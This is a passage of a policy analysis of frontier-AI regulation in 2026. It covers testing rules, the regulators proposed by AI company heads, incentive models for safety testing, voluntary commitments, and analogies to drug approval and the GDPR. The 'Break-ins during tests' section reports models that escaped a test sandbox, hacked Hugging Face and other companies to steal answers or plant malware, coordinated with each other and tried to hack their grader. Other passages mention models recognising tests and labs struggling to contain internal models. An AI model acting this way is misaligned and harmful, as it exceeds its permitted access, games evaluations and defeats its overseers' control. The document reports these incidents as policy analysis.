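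The method also works best for a company that has its own records of real use. Public collections of conversations gave weaker but still informative predictions, so an independent tester could do some of the testing. A sample of ordinary conversations is unlikely to contain a rare catastrophe, so testers still need deliberately difficult prompts to look for one.

### What different rules ask of the science

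A legislature that wants safer models can choose among several kinds of rule, and a pass mark written into the statute is only one of them. These rules require different amounts of scientific knowledge.

| Rule | What the company must do | What the science must supply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test | Meet a set limit | A test that predicts behaviour in real use | A dangerous model can pass |
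| Disclosure | Publish its tests and results | Measurements that others can understand and compare | A company can publish an alarming result and release the model anyway |
| Safety framework | Write and follow a policy on risk | Enough knowledge to tell a sensible policy from a poor one | A company can write a vague policy |
| Outside audit | Let independent experts check its work | Agreed methods and enough qualified auditors | Auditors may check only the paperwork |

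The fixed test is the only one of these rules that needs a valid threshold from the start. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) warns that regulators who rely on benchmark scores also take on the benchmarks' faults. Models may have seen the questions in training, or the test may have become so easy that it no longer distinguishes between models.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that the EU's code requires safety frameworks to meet specified criteria for managing risk. European officials therefore have to judge whether a framework is good enough, while Californian officials enforcing SB 53 mostly have to check that a company follows its own framework.

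An auditor can also check that a company followed a procedure without proving that the underlying test is valid. For example, the auditor might confirm that the company ran its chemical-weapons test on the final version of the model, recorded the result and added the safeguards it had promised. Thomas (2026) argues in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that rules about procedures are easier to verify than rules about outcomes. Nguyen and colleagues want regulators to certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring, since a certificate for one model on one day soon goes out of date. But a company can follow every step of a procedure even if the test it uses is worthless.

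*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes something between a pass mark and a check of procedures. A company would have to support each important claim about a system with evidence, rely on the system only as far as that evidence allows, and let others challenge its conclusions. The paper states that "no universal accuracy threshold establishes validity". A developer that called its model safe for use in hospitals would have to show that the tests involved patients and decisions similar to those in the hospitals. Regulators would need considerable expertise to judge such arguments, and companies would find the regulators' decisions harder to predict than the result of a numerical pass mark.

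### Three proposed regulators

By mid-July 2026 the heads of three leading AI companies had each proposed a regulator based on an existing one. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares the plans of Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

| | Amodei | Hassabis | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | FAA, the American aviation regulator | FINRA, which polices American brokers and takes its funding from them | IAEA, the international nuclear agency |
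| Who sets the standard | A federal agency | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | A US-led international forum |
| Who tests | Qualified third parties, as well as the developers | The new body, with government agencies and laboratories on national security | Outside evaluators, with the forum certifying companies and countries |
| Who can block a release | The federal agency, from the start | Nobody at first; later the body could keep a model off the American market | The forum, by limiting access to advanced models and markets |

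Amodei's plan relies the most on the science of testing from the start, because an agency that blocks a model must be able to defend its decision. According to The Decoder, the compulsory tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. Decisions about hacking and biology would be easier to defend, because the agency could act on an ability that a model had demonstrated. For loss of control, it would also have to judge whether a model that behaved well in a test would do so outside it. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its version of the proposal that the field of evaluating and governing AI "is young" and that it is more confident about some parts of the plan than others.

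Hassabis would start with voluntary testing. Companies would share models with the body up to 30 days before release, and it would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Formal rules could follow once the testing proves "effective and robust", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Testing could then become compulsory for any model a company wanted to distribute in the United States (Fortune, 2026). If the body found major risks, it could also coordinate a slowdown in development, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

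Thomas, who had suggested an AI version of FINRA three months earlier, describes how such a body could enforce a test. If a model scored above a set threshold on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to submit the results of further tests before release. If the developer released the model without them, the body could suspend the model and fine the company. FINRA can put minor rule changes into effect at once, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the government agency that supervises it, then has 60 days to reverse them. A similar power would let an AI regulator replace a test soon after models had learned to beat it, without waiting for Congress.

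FINRA's funding is a less attractive model. Nguyen and colleagues compare companies that pay for their own evaluation to the banks that paid for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, but only outside money would fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested." Separate public-interest institutions would run the evaluations.

Altman's international forum would need governments as well as scientists to agree on what a test result means. A country might distrust a certification process that kept its own companies out of the market. OpenAI has also published a framework for American law. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, finds that the framework explains how federal law would preempt state law in far more detail than how systems would be measured, which thresholds would apply or who would do the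 assessments. Congress could enact the preemption long before the tests existed.

### Whether to wait for better evidence

The case for waiting is strongest when a law would require a fixed test. Customers and officials might be less careful with an officially certified model, even if the test was poor. Companies would also have a reason to train their models to pass the test, which would make it a worse guide to safety. Legislators are slow to amend statutes, and Thomas notes that a framework designed for GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4.

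Hassabis's condition that testing must first be shown to work is a moderate form of this argument. But somebody has to decide when that has been shown, and the companies own much of the evidence. If they share only what they choose, the condition might never be met, or they might declare it met too early.

Supporters of early legislation reply that legal duties to report would produce the missing evidence. In the OpenAI study, researchers could measure their errors only because they had written down their forecasts and had records of what happened after release. A law could require every large developer to do the same and publish the comparison. Regulators would then learn which tests predict real behaviour and which are little better than chance. Companies have not been voluntarily becoming more open. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which the NeurIPS paper cites, gave the industry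 an average of 40 out of 100 in 2025, and the leading developers' average had fallen by 9 points in a year.

A law that requires reporting must also specify what to report. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tried six ways of measuring whether openly available models recognise tests, and the results barely agreed. If a law told companies only to report "evaluation awareness", each could choose the measure that made its model look best. A duty to report bad results can also discourage companies from looking for them, so legislators would probably have to require a minimum amount of testing.

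Nguyen and colleagues think the open questions are reasons to design a regulator carefully rather than to delay one. They want the regulator to state plainly that its early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence. That position is sensible for duties to report, keep records and admit auditors, which can be useful while the tests are still poor, but it does not justify treating a model's good behaviour in a test as permission to release it. Lofgren's objection to SB 1047 was therefore strong against the ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk, which depended on judging that risk correctly, but much weaker against the duty to record tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

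## Whether developers will make AI safe without legal rules

A legal duty to keep records, report incidents or admit auditors adds little if AI companies would do these things anyway. They have some reason to, since an accident can drive away customers and bring lawsuits. Whether that is enough depends on how much of the harm a company would have to pay for and how careful its competitors are.

### A worthwhile test that nobody runs

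Suppose a developer could run one more safety test before releasing a model. The delay would cost $50 million, and the test would cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one percentage point (these figures are invented). One per cent of $10 billion is $100 million, so on average the test would save society twice what it costs.

For the developer, the test is not worth the money. The company has only $2 billion to pay compensation, so a disaster would bankrupt it and other people would bear four-fifths of the loss. The test therefore saves the developer a fifth of $100 million, or $20 million, which is $30 million less than the test costs. A developer that cared only about money would skip it. Even a rich company might expect to pay for only part of a disaster, because victims may be unable to prove whose model harmed them.

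Now add a rival that would win $60 million of business from the developer during the delay. That money only moves from one company to another, so the test is as valuable to society as before. But a developer that tests alone now loses $110 million, and would skip the test even if it had to pay for the whole disaster. If the rival's model carries the same risk, each company gains or loses the following amounts, compared with a world in which neither tests:

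| | Each company pays for all the harm it causes | Each company pays for a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Both test | Each gains $50 million | Each loses $30 million |
| Only one tests | The tester loses $10 million and its rival gains $60 million | The tester loses $90 million and its rival gains $60 million |
| Neither tests | $0 | $0 |

The middle column is a prisoner's dilemma. Both companies do better if both test than if neither does, but each does best by skipping the test while the other runs it. They could solve this by agreeing to test and checking on each other. In the right-hand column, they have no reason to agree because testing would leave both poorer. They would test only if the law required it, or if the law made them pay for more of the harm and also let them agree to test.

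Real companies may face a similar problem. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) warns that competition could produce a "race to the bottom on safety", and that fear of antitrust action may deter developers from testing models together.

Companies may still do some safety work without legal rules. If the test cost $15 million and no rival were waiting, the developer would run it for its own benefit. Companies are most likely to neglect expensive precautions against rare disasters that would mostly hurt other people.

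### What became of the companies' promises

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included attacking their own models in tests, protecting the models from theft, and reporting what the models can and cannot do. The companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

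*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses 16 companies against the commitments using 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting employees who might steal a model. Two of the researchers separately answered every question for each company, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the answers and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

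The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Every company had described its model's capabilities, which also helps to sell the model. Eleven of the 16 companies got no points for protecting their models' weights from theft, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that they shared information with the government.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company could protect its model weights well and still score zero because it hadn't disclosed how, perhaps for good security reasons. Many companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images only because they made no models that produce either. The study also cannot show whether the promises changed companies' behaviour, because nobody had scored the companies before 2023.

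The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies in six areas. The institute is a non-profit that published a well-known letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI development. It gathered evidence on the companies up to 3 June, and five of them also answered its questionnaire. Seven outside experts decided the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, each got a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

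The reviewers found that no company had run controlled trials of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm. Almost none had arranged a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. No company scored above a D+ in what the institute calls existential safety, which concerns extreme risks from future systems.

The grades partly reflect the institute's views on policy, because the index measures support for regulation as well as safety. One of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and another is the company's record on safety legislation. A company that built safe models but lobbied against new laws could therefore lose marks. Mistral's last place is also weak evidence about European law, because the Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models.

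Changes to the companies' safety frameworks are better evidence that their promises are fragile. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models come close to a danger threshold. OpenAI's 2025 revision of its framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. In 2026 Anthropic replaced a promise to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending partly on its competitors. ARI, the advocacy group that wants the government to do the first audits, says that "no external standard stood in the way" of such changes. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a lasting replacement.

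A company can reply that an honest conditional promise is better than an unconditional one it would not keep. That is a fair defence of its honesty, but in making it the company concedes that competition limits how careful it will be.

Five of the nine companies published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, which suggests that legal duties encouraged them to write more down. But SB 53's penalties for breaking a published framework may also have given companies a reason to promise less.

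### Break-ins during tests

OpenAI received one of the three best grades for risk assessment in the July index. That month, it disclosed that its models had escaped from a test of their hacking skills. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) summarise the incident in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*. One of the models was already public and another was still in testing. They exploited an unknown software flaw to get from their closed environment onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the test answers. Hugging Face's security staff noticed the intrusion, and OpenAI says it did too.

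After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. A contractor had connected a test environment to the internet by mistake. In one case the models stole data, and in another they planted malware. By September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, and that the models discounted evidence that the systems around them were real.

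Meta confirmed a similar break-in. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

Voluntary disclosure achieved a good deal here. Anthropic might never have searched its records if OpenAI had not disclosed its incident. The evaluator METR investigated the OpenAI incident, and *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the agents had been communicating and working together before the attack. Members of Congress demanded urgent action. Amodei writes that the agents also tried to hack the program that graded them, and that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it.

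However, nobody at Anthropic had noticed its break-ins at the time. Freedman and Hadfield argue that if either company had stayed silent, no independent institution would have discovered the incidents, confirmed what happened or required disclosure. This claim is slightly too strong, because Hugging Face had detected the attack on its own systems and could have disclosed it publicly. California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, although a break-in that injures nobody may not count as one.

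A duty to report would not have helped with the incidents that Anthropic had missed, so a law would also have to make companies monitor their tests or let outsiders examine the records. Freedman and Hadfield support the FRONTIER Act partly because it would license independent organisations to judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. They point out that Boeing does not decide alone whether an aircraft is ready to fly, although the FAA had just let the company resume certifying its own new aircraft.

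### The call to slow down

The Hugging Face incident also changed how some industry leaders talked about the speed of AI development. Sam Altman said it had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said developers might have to pace their work to give society time to adapt.

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading developers asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

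Amodei went further on 12 September, in the essay that set out his three steps. Four days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had announced that he was leaving the industry. Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because he thought Anthropic was more cautious. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

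Amodei says he thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world, so testing them for dangerous behaviour was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal, and that even an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. He uses "pacing" to mean leaving enough time for safety work and outside checks without halting progress.

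Altman and Elon Musk backed the call, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. Trump answered that whoever wins with AI wins, and called the people who wanted to slow down a negative force. On 14 September he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a public event, and described fears about AI as a "hoax", according to Compton (2026) in *Trump calls Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang during summit*.

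Huang also played down the risks. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026) reports that he praised Coxon's courage but thought the panic presented people with a false choice. Nvidia would lose sales if its customers trained fewer models, though that does not make Huang wrong. Safety research and faster progress can go together, as when a model becomes both more reliable and more useful. But a company does have to choose between them when finishing a test would delay a release.

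The companies support slowing down only under strict conditions. The Future of Life Institute notes that the offers made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as of July depended on well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, all stopping at once on terms they could verify. None of the three had said exactly what would start or end a pause. Lawfare quotes one leading developer as expecting to slow down or pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner".

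Companies in a prisoner's dilemma would make offers like these, but so would companies that wanted credit for caution and expected never to have to act on it. The steps companies take alone are more informative. OpenAI paused its own training after the breach, and Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators whatever its competitors did. Sacks is therefore right that companies can take some precautions without permission or an antitrust waiver. But a short pause and access for outside evaluators are much smaller sacrifices than falling a year behind a rival, which no leading company has offered to do alone.

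Some employees at AI companies doubt that the present arrangements are enough. Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. The companies had struggled in internal tests to contain or control models far more powerful than their public ones. Some insiders thought engineers could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

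Both sides of the argument about regulation can cite the report. The companies had not released the models, as a responsible company would do without a law. But the employees know more about these models than any regulator, and many of them were worried. Staff were also discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic commented that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and one of the models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released. A law that required approval only before release would not address that danger.

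### Liability, insurance and reputation

Opponents of new AI rules can point out that companies already answer to the courts. Families have filed a growing number of wrongful-death suits against OpenAI, Google and others, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm by users who later died by suicide. The parents of Adam Raine allege that OpenAI removed safeguards over time. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also cite a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. Payments of that size can change how a company designs its products.

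Liability also makes sense while the science of testing AI is immature. In the debate over SB 1047, Anthropic argued that a developer that must pay for a disaster has a reason to find out which precautions work.

But courts mostly deal with harm that has already happened and that victims can trace to someone. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that it is still unclear whether AI developers or their customers should be accountable. Liability is also a weak response to near misses. Amodei describes the economic damage from the Hugging Face incident as minimal, so a lawsuit over it might cost OpenAI little, even though the same behaviour in a more capable model could be catastrophic.

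Legislators can use both liability and regulation. ARI wants any federal AI law to preserve claims under state law, and does not want compliance with federal rules to protect a company from being sued. A company would then have a reason to do more than the rules require.

Insurance could make a developer pay now for a remote danger. In the invented example, an insurer that covered the whole $10 billion could charge $100 million less for a model that had passed the test, and the developer would spend $50 million to get that discount. The insurer would also have a reason to find out which tests reduce losses.

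This insurance market hardly exists yet. Freedman and Hadfield explain that insurers have no trusted outside source of information about catastrophic AI risks, and they expect independent verification to supply one. Even with verification, a developer that could pay only a fifth of a disaster's damages before going bankrupt has little reason to buy cover for the rest, so a law or a large customer might have to require it.

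Reputation may matter more than lawsuits or insurance. Suppose the same disaster would also cost the developer $5 billion in lost business. One per cent of that is $50 million, which raises the value of the test to the developer from $20 million to $70 million. It would then run the test if no rival were waiting. Competition could even encourage testing if customers preferred a tested model and were willing to wait for it. Amodei says that Anthropic has always tried to create such a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety.

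Companies have made real progress on safety without being legally required to. Examples include Anthropic's work on blackmail, described earlier, and the labelling of AI-generated sound and images. Wang and colleagues found that the eight companies whose models generate such content scored 84% on average for labelling it, many of them by following an industry standard. But progress has been uneven. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the research group FAR.AI tried to break the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions and succeeded with two. Stanford HAI finds that responsible practices are spreading, but more slowly than companies are deploying AI.

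Customers can reward developers for safety only if they can see which models are safer. A hospital choosing between two models can compare their prices and try them out, but it cannot easily find out how often each has broken out of a test environment. Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public has no independent way to tell a developer with excellent safety practices from a mediocre one. If so, a law that required comparable disclosures might help customers reward safer developers.

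### Self-regulation and Tom Wheeler's objection

Some people want the industry to provide that information itself. An essay in City Journal argues that self-regulation offers "the best prospect for sensible measures" on AI. Google proposed a supervised version in June 2026, shortly before Hassabis set out his similar plan for a regulator modelled on FINRA. *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026) suggests that an industry-backed organisation under federal oversight could set standards for frontier models and verify independent audits. The audits would be voluntary, so the companies that most need them could decline.

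*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced in October, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. It also describes three bills in Congress that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, thinks the AI industry should not be left to govern itself. *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, his September 2026 article for the Brookings Institution, is about how to ensure that AI companies make decisions in the public interest. In another Brookings essay, on the Trump administration's policy framework, he writes that "power does not regulate itself". He thinks the rules should come from democratic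 institutions answerable to the public.

Like the rights critics' complaint, this argument is partly about who should decide, so it applies even to careful companies. Insurance or concern for its reputation might lead a developer to choose an acceptable level of risk, but neither would give the people exposed to that risk a say.

Wheeler's argument does not show that any particular law would make AI safer, and there is little evidence either way. Wang and colleagues point out that voluntary and compulsory AI policies are both so new that few studies have tested how well either works. Wheeler also sees a danger in legislating. In February, Wheeler's *Governing the AI Transition* (2026) counted more than 300 AI bills in Congress and about 1,200 in state legislatures, and warned that lawmakers "tend to define tomorrow in terms of what is known today".

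## Whether regulation slows beneficial work

Laws can also do harm by slowing or stopping useful work. A medicine that reaches patients a year late helps nobody during that year, and delaying an AI model that could have found the medicine does similar harm. Most supporters of regulation accept that it does some harm, but they disagree with its opponents about how much, and about whether rules meant to make AI safer could hold back safety research.

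### How rules slow work

Complying with a law takes time because someone has to write the documents, keep the records and answer the auditors. At an AI company, this work may fall to the same few specialists who design the safety tests, leaving them less time for testing.

Even when the paperwork is easy, customers go without a new model while its developer waits for approval. If the new model fixes a safety fault in the old one, they keep using the faulty version in the meantime.

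Companies also lose time when they don't know what a law will require. According to the law firm Cooley, the EU's postponement of duties for high-risk AI systems took effect on 27 July 2026, only six days before the original deadline. Companies had known since November 2025 that the European Commission wanted a delay, but a cautious company would have kept preparing for the earlier date.

In the United States, companies also worry about conflicting state laws. Koonin counts some 370 AI measures introduced in state legislatures in 2026. Wheeler's count was about three times as high, so the number depends on what one includes. Many of these bills never become law. When two laws have similar requirements, a company can often follow the stricter one. A developer that reports an incident to New York within 72 hours can send much the same report to California well within that state's 15-day deadline.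 Compliance costs more when the laws define an incident differently, because lawyers then have to decide under each law whether one has occurred. Federal preemption could remove such conflicts, but it could also remove any protection the state laws provide.

Limits on open models could do particular damage to safety research. Outsiders need a model's weights to study its internal workings in full, and the leading companies mostly keep theirs secret. The 2026 comparison of six ways to measure whether models recognise tests, for example, used openly available models. If a law held developers responsible for everything other people did with a published model, fewer would publish, and independent researchers would have less to study. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act forbids open models, so for now the concern is mostly about proposals. Published weights also let criminals remove a model's safeguards,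 so the benefit to researchers does not settle whether a developer should publish a particular model.

A badly drafted rule can shut out even a company's own researchers. The June 2026 order on Fable 5, for example, applied to Anthropic's foreign employees regardless of what they were working on.

### An invented example of review before release

Suppose a law makes 100 models wait a month for review, and each delay costs developers and customers $200 million (all figures here are invented). The delays cost $20 billion in total. One of the models would cause $10 billion of harm if its developer released it, and the review has a 50% chance of stopping it. On average the review prevents $5 billion of harm, so it costs four times what it saves. The review would break even if the harm were $40 billion.

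More generally, a review is worth its cost if

*p* × *H* > *n* × *c*

where *p* is the chance that it stops the dangerous model, *H* is the harm that model would do, *n* is the number of models that wait and *c* is the cost of each delay. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different results:

| Version of the example | Cost of delay | Harm prevented on average | Harm at which the two balance |
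|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $20 billion | $5 billion | $40 billion |
| The review has an 80% chance of stopping the dangerous model | $20 billion | $8 billion | $25 billion |
| The review takes a quarter of the time | $5 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| Only ten models wait, including the dangerous one | $2 billion | $5 billion | $4 billion |

With these numbers, covering fewer models helps more than improving the test. But lawmakers would have to know which ten models to cover, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because he thought a small, specialised model might be as dangerous as a large one.

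The result in this example also depends heavily on the size of the danger, about which Sacks and Amodei disagree. Amodei fears damage of hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than the $40 billion at which even the original version breaks even. If the worst realistic outcome is closer to the Hugging Face break-in, none of the four versions is worth its cost.

### Drug approval after 1962

The best-known attempt to measure how much regulation slows beneficial work concerns American medicines. Since 1938 the law had required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects in Europe, Congress also required them to prove that a drug worked, and it removed the deadline for the agency's decision. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the 1938 law.

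The number of new chemical compounds introduced as drugs fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. To estimate how much of this fall the law had caused, the economist Sam Peltzman, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), used data from before the change to predict the number of new drugs based on prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. The model implied that companies would have kept introducing about 41 a year, and Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

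Losing these drugs mattered only if they would have been useful. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors, demand for new drugs would have fallen once doctors had tried them, but before 1962 it generally held up. He also looked at American Medical Association reviews, in which experts doubted the value of 16 of the 80 drugs they assessed from 1960–62 and 9 of the 94 from 1964–70. The law may therefore have kept out some poor drugs, but Peltzman estimated that patients lost far more by missing good drugs than they gained by avoiding poor ones. He put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

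His method attributes the effects of anything else that changed after 1962 to the law. Thalidomide had made doctors and companies more cautious in many countries, and researchers may already have made the easiest discoveries. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas therefore compared the United States with Britain, which introduced safety reviews in 1963 but required no proof of effectiveness until 1971. They measured how many new drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced for a given amount of research spending. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, that number fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Much of the decline was therefore international, but they concluded that the American law had probably at least doubled the cost of a new drug. The average time the FDA took to approve a drug also rose from 7 months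 to 27, according to data they call crude.

More recent evidence also suggests that faster approval can be valuable. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2022) finds that lower barriers for generic drugs after 2017 led to more competition and lower prices, and that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Mulligan adds that people waiting for an approved treatment often use others that the FDA does not control and that may be unsafe or ineffective.

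These studies are a good reason to put a deadline on any review of AI models. They are weaker evidence against having a review at all, because American companies had to show, both before and after 1962, that their drugs were safe. Peltzman measured the cost of adding a test of effectiveness and removing the deadline, and nobody proposes making AI companies prove that their models are useful. His 1973 paper also left out drug safety, although he wrote a year later that losses from unsafe drugs seemed "trivial compared to gains from innovation".

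Unlike a dangerous model, a dangerous drug mainly harms the people who take it, so doctors can notice the first cases and stop prescribing it. A model that helped someone release a pathogen would harm people who had never used it, perhaps without warning. Mulligan's point about unapproved treatments applies better to AI, because if reviewed models arrive late, some people will download an unreviewed one, possibly from another country.

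### Apps and the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018, is a closer comparison because it applies to software. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. It reports that the law drove out about a third of the available apps, and that the number of new apps per quarter then fell by 47%.

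Janßen and colleagues consider the drop in new apps more serious than the loss of existing ones. Abandoned apps usually have few users, but developers cannot reliably predict which new apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations within about a year fell nearly as sharply as the total number of new apps, so the missing apps probably included some that many people would have liked. The researchers estimate that consumers would eventually get 32% less value from the app market. This estimate does not include the value of privacy, although apps did become less intrusive, partly because of a trend that began before the law.

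Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study had no control group and had overlooked that Google had begun removing outdated apps from its store. More than 116,000 disappeared on a single day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store shrank by only about a tenth in the quarters after the law, much as it had before.

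The purge is a good explanation for the disappearance of old apps but a weaker one for the lack of new ones, because Janßen and colleagues found that new arrivals fell by half in Apple's store too. Still, the GDPR covers any company that handles EU residents' data, wherever it is based, so there was no unaffected market for comparison, and something else could have discouraged developers on both platforms.

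Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. More than a third complained that they did not know the law's details. These responses are better evidence that the law stopped some apps than of how many it stopped, particularly since the survey could not reach developers who had left the business.

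The GDPR applies to a student with one app as well as to Google, while most of SB 53's duties apply only to very large developers. The app study therefore gives reason for caution about broad laws, such as the AI Act's rules for companies that make hiring software. It is much weaker evidence about rules for a handful of frontier developers.

### What AI laws cost

In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, predicted that the proposed AI Act would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. It took an estimate of 17% in extra costs from a study for the European Commission and seems to have applied it to all spending on AI. *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), a reply from the study's own researchers published by CEPS, objected that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, which they assumed made up a tenth of the total, and only to companies that did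 none of the required work already. The first correction alone would reduce €30 billion to about €3 billion.

Small companies could still face a large bill. A provider of high-risk systems must have a quality management system, a set of procedures for checking its own work. CEPS estimated that creating one from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. Commission staff left this cost out of their own assessment because they thought most companies making AI already had such systems, but Ben Mueller included it in the think tank's report. He said the debate "rests on what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk", as quoted in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021).

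Mueller was right about that, and CEPS acknowledged that other researchers could challenge its figure of a tenth. As in the invented example, the total depends heavily on how many systems the law covers. Both forecasts were also based on a draft that did not yet include duties for general-purpose models. Since the high-risk duties do not apply yet, nobody can compare the forecasts with what companies pay.

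The European Commission now thinks it can reduce the burden. Eunews (2025) reported that in November 2025 the Commission proposed simpler technical documentation for smaller companies, which it expected to save at least €225 million a year. The Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) gives a more widely advertised figure of up to €5 billion by 2029, but that figure covers a whole package of digital reforms.

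No comparable estimate seems to exist for SB 53, which has been in force only since January 2026. The law probably costs the largest developers little, because several had written safety frameworks before it required them. Anthropic released several new models in 2026, although it might have released them sooner without the law. The Fable 5 order relied on export law, so its effects should not count against SB 53.

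### Koonin's three constraints

Koonin objects to the cost of regulating AI development. He also argues that attempts to limit it worldwide would fail because inspectors could not verify compliance, countries would put their own interests first, and people would refuse to give up its benefits.

Inspectors can look for a nuclear weapons programme because it needs enrichment plants and uranium. Koonin argues that AI has no such physical signature. Anyone can copy a model's weights in seconds, and from the outside, a rented computing cluster training a 70-billion-parameter model looks just like one forecasting the weather. He places biological weapons between the two, since companies that make DNA to order can check for dangerous sequences.

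His argument is most convincing for smaller models. The most capable ones need huge numbers of specialised chips, which few organisations own and which would not fit in the "bedroom" laboratory Koonin imagines. But inspectors who found a large data centre would still have to work out what it was computing, and methods for verifying that are immature. As training gets cheaper, more groups will also be able to build dangerous models without a large data centre.

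Koonin's second constraint is national self-interest. He points out that governments have repeatedly signed climate agreements, then missed or revised their targets when the costs became visible. He expects AI agreements to do worse, because a country that held back could lose military power as well as money. Authoritarian states could also cheat in secret while democracies complied openly. He therefore calls regulation that slows only Western developers "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution".

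This conclusion follows if the main danger is that a hostile country takes the lead. If the danger is that developers lose control of their models, a government has selfish reasons to require them to be careful whatever other countries do, just as it would inspect its own nuclear power stations even if a rival neglected them. China requires many chatbots to pass an assessment, for its own reasons. Koonin also supports narrow international agreements, for example on AI that designs biological weapons or attacks nuclear command systems, because countries would give up little by signing them. He notes that the historian Niall Ferguson, in another Hoover paper, draws a more ambitious lesson from the Cold War and calls for a détente with China based on AI arms control.

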